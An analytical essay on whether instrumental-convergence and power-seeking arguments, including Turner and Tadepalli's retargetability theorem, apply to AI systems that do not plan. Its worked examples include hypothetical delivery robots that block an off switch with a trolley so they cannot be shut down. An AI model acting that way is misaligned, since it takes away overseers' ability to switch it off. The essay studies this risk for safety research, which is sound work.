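# Do power-seeking and instrumental convergence arguments apply to systems that do not plan?

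## Planning, reactive policies and the case for instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate (or instrumental) aim as a means to it. For example, a machine that plays chess and a machine that mines copper both need electricity, and neither can achieve its goal if it is unplugged. Researchers who worry about advanced AI put a lot of weight on the thesis because it implies that a system with a harmless or slightly mistaken goal could still end up competing with people for control.

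The usual argument for instrumental convergence involves an agent that plans. The agent predicts that losing its power supply would make its goal harder to achieve, so it acts to prevent the loss. Many artificial systems don't plan. A thermostat doesn't, and a neural network that plays a video game may not either. The network takes an image of the screen and outputs a button press, with no built-in stage for predicting what the press will lead to. Whether instrumental convergence applies to such systems depends on which step of the argument requires planning.

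### Two claims in one thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

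The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more exactly in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, which implies that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom had a reservation about the word "drive", because few people would say that a typical adult has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing taxes serves most of the goals that people have. He means a reason for acting, which an agent can have without feeling any urge.

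Bostrom's sentence contains two claims joined by an inference, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with most goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must further show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes much the same distinction between the value of power and its pursuit, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* builds on his analysis.

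Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present situation, which later theorems quantify. That power helps with most goals is close to true by definition. The difficulty lies entirely in the second claim, that agents will pursue power because it is useful. Thorstad doubts this claim because an agent with several goals may consider seizing power and decide against it. A system that doesn't plan raises a different doubt, since it never considers the choice. Thorstad mentions but sets aside a related problem, which is that many arguments that agents will pursue what is useful to them assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them.

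### Policies, rewards and planning

Much of the technical work on the question borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, a rule giving the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function, which attaches a number to each state or step. ("Markov" means that the present state settles those probabilities; how the world got there makes no difference.) The rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps add up to a total

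r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that maps a system's observations to actions. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. This framework does not specify how the system arrives at its actions. The finished system may also contain no representation of the reward function, which designers use to score it during training.

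Planning is choosing an action at run time by predicting and comparing the consequences of several possible courses of action. A chess program that plays out thousands of continuations before it moves is planning. A reactive policy maps observations to actions without any such comparison, but it can still be complex. It can use a memory of earlier observations, and it can be a neural network with billions of parameters.

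Model-free learning is reinforcement learning from experienced rewards, without an explicit model of how the environment works. The term describes how a system learned its behaviour, while "reactive policy" describes how it acts now, though people easily confuse the two. A network that learned model-free might have developed some ability to plan. Conversely, engineers can train a purely reactive network to copy a planner's moves.

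### Search and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) sorts these systems another way, into selection and control processes. A selection process can try options and discard them. Simulated annealing, a standard optimisation algorithm, repeatedly constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, and scores it, and only the final output matters. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses sensors to steer and can't undo a turn.

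The thermostat, the simplest controller of interest, has a sensor, a heater it can switch on and off, and a rule for correcting the temperature. An ordinary thermostat stores its target in one place, but Demski notes that a controller does not have to. If the connection between sensing and correcting is complicated enough, a system can steer towards a state that no single part represents. Plants seem to work this way, and they achieve complicated things in complicated environments.

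Demski was answering Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who had reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A trained system that does this is called a mesa-optimizer, because it is an optimizer produced by another optimisation process, training. The definition rightly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which Demski was less happy about. A trained system that steers towards a target by learned responses instead of internal search is called a mesa-controller. Demski thought that such a system might be severely misaligned, steering hard towards something its makers never wanted, though without explicitly planning to betray them.

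Search can also be part of a controller or the process that produces one. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a real game counts, and it chooses its moves by searching. Training searches over settings of a network's weights, and natural selection searches over genomes, but either may produce a controller that does no searching itself. In that case, the comparison of alternatives happened beforehand and outside the system that now acts.

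### Where the argument needs foresight

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make success more likely if it is still around, so it has an instrumental reason to be around. This part of the argument doesn't require foresight, because it relies only on facts about the goal and the world. Foresight enters when Bostrom moves from having a reason to acting on it. He argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and by intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This works well for a superintelligence, the case he mainly discusses, but the argument as he states it doesn't explain why a system without that skill would act on its instrumental reasons.

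It is less clear whether Omohundro's argument covers systems that do not plan. "Any design" should include reactive systems, but the argument starts from goal-seeking systems that model their own operation, improve themselves, and come to approximate rational economic behaviour. A system that does all this is close to planning. Eight years later, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) summarised the case with a chess example: if you want to play good chess, and a switched-off machine can't play, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is practical reasoning, which a table of chess positions and replies cannot do, however well it plays.

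Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the requirement into explicit conditions. The systems must be capable of "agentic planning", meaning that they "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. They must also have "strategic awareness", meaning that the models they plan with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the environment. Carlsmith includes these conditions because they pick out the kind of cognition a system needs before arguments about the usefulness of power bear on its behaviour. His version of instrumental convergence is therefore conditional. If a system's misbehaviour involves strategically aware planning towards a problematic objective, we should expect by default that it will also seek power in unintended ways.

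Thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires fail the planning test. The Go program AlphaGo passes it but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board. Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar, which carries out long, flexible strategies in the game StarCraft, internally represents the long-term consequences of those strategies.

Carlsmith's planning condition requires only that a system do something close enough to planning that an observer who treats it as a planner will predict it well. Any algorithm can qualify. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex and arranging a trip to New York is a plan, but all complex thought consists of simpler if-then steps, so discovering that a system runs on heuristics wouldn't settle whether it meets the condition. A reactive system that matched a planner across enough situations would meet it. The hard cases are systems that match a planner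 in only some situations.

A later essay by Carlsmith is stricter in one respect. It requires that planning drive the behaviour in question, not just that the system be able to plan, and that the system consider plans that involve seizing power. A language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects.

Carlsmith doesn't say that planning is the only possible source of power-seeking. In his 2021 report, he allows that the argument could be restated with less about agency and more about how trained systems generalise to new situations, though he thinks it is strongest when it relies on an expectation of planning. His own example is in some tension with that view. To show machines discovering the usefulness of resources, he cites agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek, which learned to take control of blocks and ramps without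 being rewarded for touching them. He concedes that it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to those agents. If they did not plan, they learned to take the blocks through something other than foresight.

### Two robots and an off switch

Training could lead a system to seek power even if it does not plan. A planner may seek power because it works out at run time that power would help. Training can produce the same behaviour by keeping behaviours that earned reward, if those that happened to gain power earned more of it. This selection by training doesn't require anything in the system to represent why the behaviour was rewarded. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, treats instrumental convergence as a separate argument from the evolutionary one, on the grounds that self-preservation is useful enough to emerge in advanced AI that never underwent natural selection.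 That separation is clear for a planner but not for a reactive system, which can behave in useful ways only if a selection process favoured that behaviour or a programmer wrote it in.

Suppose two delivery robots work in an office corridor with an off switch on the wall and a loaded trolley beside it. Delivering a parcel earns a robot a reward of 1. If a robot drives straight on, there is a 50% chance that a passer-by switches it off before it arrives. If it first pushes the trolley in front of the switch, it arrives one time step later but is certain to deliver. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

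The first robot uses its model of the corridor to compare two actions. Driving on is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Moving the trolley first is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the delivery is discounted by one step. That is higher, so the robot pushes the trolley.

The second robot has no model. It went through Q-learning, a common model-free method, which keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each step the method adjusts the entry for what the robot has just done:

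new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best entry for the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and α is a small learning rate, say 0.1. All entries start at zero, and early in training the robot often acts at random. The first time it happens to push the trolley and then drive on, the delivery raises the entry for "switch covered, drive on" from 0 to 0.1. The entry for pushing the trolley stays at 0 because the push came before any reward. On the next such run, the push leads to a state whose best entry is already 0.1, so its own entry rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Over thousands of runs, as earlier actions gain credit for the delivery, the entry for pushing settles near 0.9 and the entry for driving past an uncovered switch fluctuates around 0.5, the same figures that the first robot calculated.

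After training, the engineers could replace the robot's table of expected rewards with a list of the winning action for each state. The list would have two rules: push the trolley if the switch is uncovered, and drive on if it is covered. The robot would behave exactly as before, but nothing in it would represent a delivery, a shutdown or the future. This addresses an objection a critic could raise, that the table is a set of predictions and comparing two of its entries is a form of planning.

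The two robots behave differently when circumstances change. If someone moves the switch and updates the first robot's model, that robot recalculates, while the second keeps pushing the trolley to the old spot. Critics who think that systems without planning are too limited to be dangerous have this sort of failure in mind. But the first robot will drive past the switch if its model leaves the switch out. The second robot doesn't need a model of the switch, only enough training runs in which people used it.

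Whether both robots seek power depends on the definition. On a behavioural definition, power-seeking is behaviour that leads to situations of greater power, whatever produces it inside the system. Both robots count, because a robot that is running can deliver, mop or fetch, and a robot that is off can do none of these. A definition by motive includes only the first robot. Carlsmith uses this kind of definition when he speaks of "active efforts" to gain and maintain power that arise from problems with a system's objectives, since the second robot has no objective to go wrong. The trolley is equally in the way of a person trying to reach the switch in both cases, which is a good reason to use the behavioural definition. However, that definition also counts flukes, such as a trolley that keeps the robot running by rolling in front of the switch on a sloping floor.

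Carlsmith's later essay considers a mixed case, in which power was useful during training and reinforcement led the system to value it for its own sake. Carlsmith regards this as a real possibility but a different argument, because the prediction then depends on what a particular kind of training instils and no longer on power's usefulness for a wide range of goals. The same objection applies to the second robot, since one convenient line in one table is little evidence of convergence. If the engineers retrain the robot with rewards for mopped floors instead of parcels, and the danger from passers-by stays the same, the line about the trolley will stay the same too, but it will change if they reward the robot for standing in the corridor with its motor off. The thesis extends to reactive systems only if the first kind of reward function is much more common than the second, and if training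 reliably finds the behaviour that the first kind favours.

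## The theorem that retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power

There are infinitely many reward functions, so the claim that "most" of them favour covering an off switch needs a precise definition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives one and proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result without assuming optimality. Its theorem covers systems that choose badly, choose at random or have no goal at all.

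### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can get from state s, given a reward function R and a discount factor γ. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into a figure per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

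Suppose every state has a random reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A delivery robot that is off stays off forever, so it gets the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of being off is 1/2. A robot in the mail room can either stay there for good or move to the kitchen and stay there. An optimal policy settles in whichever room has the higher reward. The larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of being in the mail room is 2/3. With nine rooms to choose from, it would be 9/10. On this definition, an action seeks power if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative would.

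These figures change with the distribution. If being off is the only thing that earns a reward, being off has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its permutations, which give the same rewards to different states. A finite environment has finitely many permutations, so they can be counted. Turner and colleagues say that a comparison between two actions or states holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, it holds for at least as many permutations as the opposite comparison does. This definition allows an even split, but they also give conditions under which the opposite claim fails.

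"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures open after one include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other, then the action with more futures is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards. The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such an agent ends up in the best loop of states it can reach, which may be as simple as staying in one room. Suppose the robot can end up off, in the mail room or in the kitchen, and these have three different rewards. Being off is best in only a third of the permutations, so in the other two thirds the optimal policy has to avoid shutdown entirely. The mail room is also best in only a third, but the robot doesn't have to avoid it in the rest, because it can pass through the mail room on the way to the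 kitchen and can't leave the off state.

Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with a lot to gain can raise it, whereas a count of permutations gives each reward function the same weight. They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

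None of these results requires planning. The delivery robot's two-line list of rules, for example, is an optimal policy for its corridor. But the results do require optimality, and Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Their theorems therefore don't cover most of the systems that people train.

### Orbits and retargetability

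Turner and Tadepalli introduce their theorem with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating fruit and avoiding ghosts. A ghost is immediately to the player's left, so going left leads to death. Going right lets the player finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the cherry and the apple.

A decision rule takes in a parameter, θ, and returns the probability that the player ends up with an outcome in a given set. For a particular θ, the rule favours B if it makes an outcome in B more likely than an outcome in A. The parameter can be anything that affects the decision and has entries one can rearrange. In the simplest case it is a utility function, a list of numbers for how much each outcome is worth, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest number. If death is worth 10, the cherry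 5 and the apple 0, this rule picks death.

The orbit of a parameter is the set of parameters produced by permuting its entries. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, so the orbit has six members. Death has utility 10 in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximiser chooses death in two cases and survival in four.

One could stop there, having simply counted. But in a realistic environment nobody can compute a system's decision for every parameter, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a property that guarantees the majority without a full count. Take the two members of the orbit that favour death and swap death's utility with that of one of the fruits:

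| Death is best (death, cherry, apple) | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

Each swap turns a preference for death into a preference for a fruit, and no two entries in the table are the same. So at least two utility functions favour survival for each one that favours death.

Retargetability is the general form of this property. A decision rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that whenever a parameter θ favours A, φ·θ favours B, where φ·θ is θ with its entries rearranged by φ. It follows that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. Like the earlier results, this allows an even split.

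For a stronger conclusion there have to be several permutations that do the job without getting in each other's way. A rule is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if each orbit has n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet the following conditions for every θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each of the new parameters φ₁·θ, …, φₙ·θ favours B.
2. Each of them is a parameter that the rule can actually take.
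3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

The main result, Theorem 3.6, is that if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

The proof is a short count. Take any orbit, and suppose that k of its members favour A. Apply φ₁ to all k of them. One can always undo a permutation, so two different parameters can't turn into the same one, and there are k different results. All of them favour B, by condition 1. All of them are members of the orbit that the rule can take, by condition 2. Applying φ₂ to the same k parameters gives another k that favour B, and so on up to φₙ. By condition 3 these batches don't overlap. So the number of parameters that favour B is at least

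k + k + … + k (n times) = nk

which is n times the number that favour A. In the Pac-Man example k is 2 and n is 2, so at least four members of the orbit must favour survival. There are exactly four.

Condition 3 is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule for the three Pac-Man outcomes that favours death at three of the six parameters in an orbit. Either swap turns each of those three into a parameter at which the rule favours survival. Both swaps produce the same three parameters, so the split is three against three rather than two to one in favour of survival.

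The multiplier grows with the number of outcomes. Turner and colleagues conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli later proved this. In a game with one way to die at the start and 500 comparable endings for a player who survives, a maximiser would choose death for at most 1 in 501 members of any orbit.

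### Choosers that satisfy the condition

The maximiser is one of many decision rules that meet the conditions. Turner and Tadepalli's most extreme example is a rule that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random. Whatever the utilities are, it picks survival with probability 2/3 and death with probability 1/3. Survival is more likely under every parameter, so the rule meets the conditions trivially, with no retargeting needed.

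Another of the paper's rules takes a whole number from 1 to 6. The player dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Although the number isn't a utility and has nothing to do with fruit, the rule is fivefold retargetable, because swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival. Five of the six parameter values favour survival.

Satisficers are of more practical interest. A satisficer accepts anything that is good enough, and in Turner and Tadepalli's version it picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. It is natural to hope that such a system would be safer than a maximiser, because a robot that is content with ten deliveries has no reason to go to extremes for an eleventh. However, satisficers are retargetable too. The details depend on the threshold:

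- With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is good enough. The satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser, so two permutations favour death and four favour survival.
- With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both good enough. If death is worth 0, which happens in two permutations, the player is certain to survive. In the other four, death and one fruit qualify, and the player has an even chance of each.
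- With a threshold of 0, everything is good enough. The satisficer becomes the random picker, and all six permutations favour survival.

Turner and Tadepalli say that the satisficer with a threshold of 3 strictly favours survival in two-thirds of the permutations, but by their own figures it does so in only one-third, and the rest are tied. The theorem still holds, because two permutations favour survival, none favours death, and two is at least twice zero. But "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. With a threshold of 11, no outcome is good enough, so all six permutations are tied and the theorem holds again. In general, n-fold retargetability guarantees that at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit does *not* favour A, which in this example means at least two-thirds.

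These are all cases of a broader result, apart from the rule driven by an arbitrary number. Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options is retargetable, provided that the set of options has the right symmetry. This takes in some odd rules. One is a minimiser, which always picks the worst outcome. Another picks whichever outcome has a utility closest to 7. It also takes in quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options and which their proponents intended as a safer alternative to maximisers. (Turner and Tadepalli's result assumes that a quantiliser gives all options the same weight before it discards the worse ones.)

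In the Pac-Man case, suppose a rule depends only on utilities and, under some utility function, favours death, choosing it with probability above one half. If the utilities of death and the cherry are swapped, the rule chooses the cherry with death's old probability, so survival is now more likely than not. Swapping death with the apple works the same way. The two swaps can never produce the same utility function, because the cherry and the apple would then both have a probability above one half, which is impossible. So every rule of this kind is at least twofold retargetable.

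Noise doesn't weaken the tendency and can strengthen it. A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks an outcome of utility u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), so it favours better outcomes but sometimes picks worse ones, and does so more often as the temperature T rises. At a temperature of 1, it picks the outcome worth 10 about 99.3% of the time, and four of the six permutations favour survival, as they do for a maximiser. Above a temperature of about 10.4, all six permutations favour survival, because the two fruits together are more likely than death even when death is worth 10.

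| Decision rule | Permutations favouring death | Permutations favouring survival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Utility closest to 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Random picker of outcomes | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Stubborn (always death) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli call the last rule in the table stubborn. It picks death whatever its parameter is, so no permutation can redirect it, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem only requires that a rule be redirectable *away from* the smaller set. A rule that always picked the cherry would be just as rigid, but it would satisfy the conditions trivially, like the random picker, because no parameter makes it favour death.

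Many decision rules respond only partly to utilities. For example, a rule might pick death unless a fruit is worth at least 6 more than death. Its bias toward death stays the same when the utilities are swapped between outcomes. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the rule picks a fruit only when death is worth 0, so four permutations favour death and two favour survival. A designer who wanted a machine that accepts being switched off could try to build in a bias like this instead of relying on a well-chosen utility function, but the bias would have to be large compared with the utilities at stake. If a fruit needed to be worth only 4 more, four of the six permutations would favour survival.

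The symmetry requirement limits where the theorem applies. For the general result, B must contain n separate relabelled copies of A, and the relabelling must leave the overall set of options unchanged. Suppose a player who goes right for a fruit gets it only 90% of the time and dies otherwise. Going left is still certain death, but no option now guarantees a cherry, so relabelling death as cherry produces an option that the player doesn't have, and the proof fails. A maximiser would still favour survival in four of the six permutations, since the conditions are sufficient for the tendency but not necessary. In an irregular environment, though, one would have to show the tendency some other way. Turner and colleagues noted the same problem with their earlier theorem and left "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

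### What the random picker shows

The random picker has no goal and makes no comparison, and its choices are no better for one utility function than for another. It still tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. The same fact explains the results for the other rules. Averaged over all six permutations, the probability of death is exactly one-third for the maximiser, the minimiser, the Boltzmann-rational chooser and the satisficer with a threshold of 3, as it is for the random picker, because death is one of the three outcomes. Rules that depend only on utilities differ in which permutations lead to death, but over a whole orbit each outcome has the same average probability.

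In Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence, an agent needs foresight to act on its reason for self-preservation. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require foresight. It compares how many parameter settings lead to each kind of outcome, and it holds whether or not anything inside the system represents those outcomes. A table of replies can satisfy the theorem's conditions just as a planner can, if changing some parameter changes the table in the right way.

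The theorem supports only a modest conclusion, because a count of permutations isn't a probability and people don't choose reward functions by permuting them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about how a given agent will behave from how an agent with permuted values behaves.

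Turning these counts into probabilities requires a further assumption, which Tarsney (2025) makes explicit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another, so we should treat every permutation of its utilities as equally likely. Four permutations out of six then become a two-in-three chance. But we rarely know so little about a system that somebody designed for a purpose.

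Tarsney criticises the earlier theorems for assuming too much about agents' goals, in particular that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards or were trained with that aim. This is true of the 2019 paper but not of Theorem 3.6, which doesn't involve rewards. Tarsney's own framework allows any utility function over final outcomes but assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so it doesn't cover the random picker or the satisficer.

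Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. For example, suppose an agent can have a cherry for certain or toss a coin for an apple or a pear. If the three fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the cherry has the higher expected utility in four of the six permutations. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the coin toss has the higher expected utility in four of the six. The majority changes from one orbit to another, so we can't say which option the agent will tend to choose without knowing something about its utilities. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use for prediction, but of more use for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible because an option that puts every outcome within reach is at least as good as any other for every utility function. Most reactive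 systems seem far from that position, since they can reach only a few outcomes and have no prospect of reaching them all.

### Choosing a destination and turning the wheel

The theorem assumes that the random picker chooses an outcome at random, rather than individual actions, and that the outcome then happens. This assumption matters a great deal for systems that don't plan. Turner and Tadepalli write that "randomly turning a steering wheel is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination". Someone who drives to a random address in a city will usually stay on the road, stop for petrol and avoid other cars, since nearly all destinations require this, whereas someone who turns the wheel at random will go off the road within seconds.

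The difference can be enormous. Suppose the nearest fruit is ten junctions away and each junction has three exits, only one of them right. A player who picks exits at random will take the direct route about once in 59,000 attempts (3¹⁰ = 59,049), and a ghost will probably end most of the other attempts. A player who picks an outcome at random, with no preference for fruit over death, and then reliably brings it about will get a fruit two times out of three.

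The mathematics leaves out where this skill comes from. In a longer game, Turner and Tadepalli define their random picker as selecting a reachable final screen and then "some policy" that leads to it. Finding such a policy may be the hardest part of the problem. A planner can search for one among possible courses of action. A reactive system must already have the right responses, and if it lacks the ones that lead to the fruit, permuting its utilities can't redirect it from death to the fruit. So the theorem requires competence at reaching many different outcomes, though not foresight. Turner and Tadepalli use another game, Montezuma's Revenge, to distinguish systems that can be redirected only between immediate actions from those that can be redirected between distant outcomes.

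A finished reactive policy may have no parameter to permute. The delivery robot with two rules will keep pushing the trolley whatever anyone now decides to reward. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms it is stubborn, though its fixed behavior keeps it switched on. The engineers can only redirect the training that produced the rules, by changing the reward and running it again. If the theorem explains why the robot covers the switch, it does so by applying to the training process, which must be able to reach many different outcomes.

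## Whether the theorem covers policies produced by training

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to training. They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. Training takes in a parameter θ, usually a reward function, and produces a policy. Most learning algorithms start from random settings and explore at random, so each θ can produce a range of policies, some more likely than others. Each policy leads to some course of events in its environment. Training with θ therefore has some probability of producing a system that ends up in a set of outcomes B, and the theorem requires only this probability.

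A finished policy, such as the delivery robot's two rules, need not be retargetable itself. But the training process and the policy it produces are separate only in systems that stop learning. The essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that a system with a training cut-off is first shaped by feedback and then acts on what it has learned, while continual learners such as people do both at the same time. A robot that kept updating its table while it worked could unlearn the trolley habit, so it would be both reactive and retargetable.

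It is a further question whether any real training process meets the theorem's conditions.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the example of an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Learning systems are known to struggle with the game because rewards are so rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether training tends to produce a policy that leaves the first room, which counts as seeking power because the player can then reach many more states.

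The first case is a maximiser. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen at step 1,000, and every possible screen has its own reward. Far more screens require leaving the room than staying in it, since other rooms, point totals and inventories multiply the possibilities. If there are at least n times as many, every orbit contains at least n times as many reward functions that favour leaving as favour staying. The proof swaps the rewards of the "stay" screens with those of n separate batches of "leave" screens. A player could also leave, come back and end on a screen that was reachable without leaving, but this only adds to the cases of leaving.

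Designers don't assign a separate reward to every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that gives each of four kinds of item a value and adds up the values of the items in the final inventory. In the first room, the player can get a key or nothing. Elsewhere, the player can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's value can be swapped with the value of any of these three items, so the multiplier is three.

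Both results concern a maximiser, which one could build by searching every course of action 1,000 steps deep. Such a system is about as different from a reactive one as possible. The argument about algorithms that train policies is less formal.

One of these is DQN, the deep Q-network of 2015. It works like the delivery robot's table, except that a neural network estimates the entries from the screen. In published experiments, the basic version scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, so it never picked up even the first key. Suppose someone makes the key worth 100 points, or the sword 1,000. DQN never touches an item, so every step of training still earns zero and the network gets the same adjustments as before. Every reward function of this kind therefore produces a policy that stays in the first room, and permuting the rewards doesn't change that.

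Now take a learner that can explore the first room and three more to the right. If it stays, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Suppose all the items have different, positive values. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if training produces a policy that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the policy would leave to get the sword. Swapping the two values makes the same learner leave. Because this one swap turns every case of staying into a case of leaving, the learner is simply retargetable.

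Given the inventories the paper lists, a perfect maximiser would leave in either case, since a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone. The swap matters for a less thorough learner that settles for the more valuable single item. It also matters that the values aren't all zero, because permuting zeros changes nothing and a learner without any reward signal tends to stay where it started.

Go-Explore, the algorithm Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues used to solve the game in 2021, discovers many more places and records how to get back to them. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

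| Decision-maker | Change to the rewards | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, a reward for each final screen | Swap "stay" and "leave" screens | At least n times as many reward functions favour leaving | Proved |
| Maximiser, a value for each item | Swap the key with another item | At least three times as many favour leaving | Proved |
| DQN | Any change to item values | None | Inferred from published scores |
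| Learner that can explore four rooms | Swap key and sword | Staying turns into leaving | Informal argument about an imagined learner |
| Go-Explore | Changes to item values | Redirects it more widely | Expectation |

Turner and Tadepalli generalise from the last three rows, though they say they are speculating. They suggest that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them toward many different outcomes, so better training should produce stronger tendencies to seek power. In 2022 they thought it was safe to train an agent on a task because agents at the time could not learn action sequences complicated enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes.

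They also conjecture that if a training process approaches a limit that tends to seek power, it will show the same tendency after some finite amount of training. This would be useful for the delivery robot, because Q-learning with a table approaches an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. But the conjecture sets no bound on how long that takes. A learner that has to find the first key by chance may need more training than is practical.

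### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose a learner only ever makes this first move. It tries the actions, gets a reward straight after each, and learns a policy of taking the action with the highest estimated reward. This is a bandit problem, and the policy is about as simple as a reactive policy can be. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this learning process is fourfold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions. So within each orbit, at least four times as many reward functions make it favour another action as make it favour "down".

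They then suppose that the player will die unless the first action is "down", which leads to a ladder. If the five actions have rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, there are 120 possible orders. "Down" has the highest reward in 24 of them, and a learner that has tried every action survives. In the other 96, it dies. The theorem holds as it did for Pac-Man, but the learner now dies in four times as many orders as it survives.

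Suppose instead that rewards depend on where the player ends up, and that the ladder leads to nine possible final rooms, so death is one of ten outcomes. A learner that reliably reaches the outcome with the highest reward goes down the ladder in nine-tenths of the permutations. The player and the danger are the same as before, but the rewards are now permuted among ten outcomes instead of five actions.

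A system without foresight isn't limited to the first case, even though it only responds to the present screen. Both of these learners could produce the same kind of policy, which takes in a screen and outputs an action, but they differ in how training assigns credit. If credit for a final room reaches back to the first move, the finished policy can go down the ladder without representing anything that lies below.

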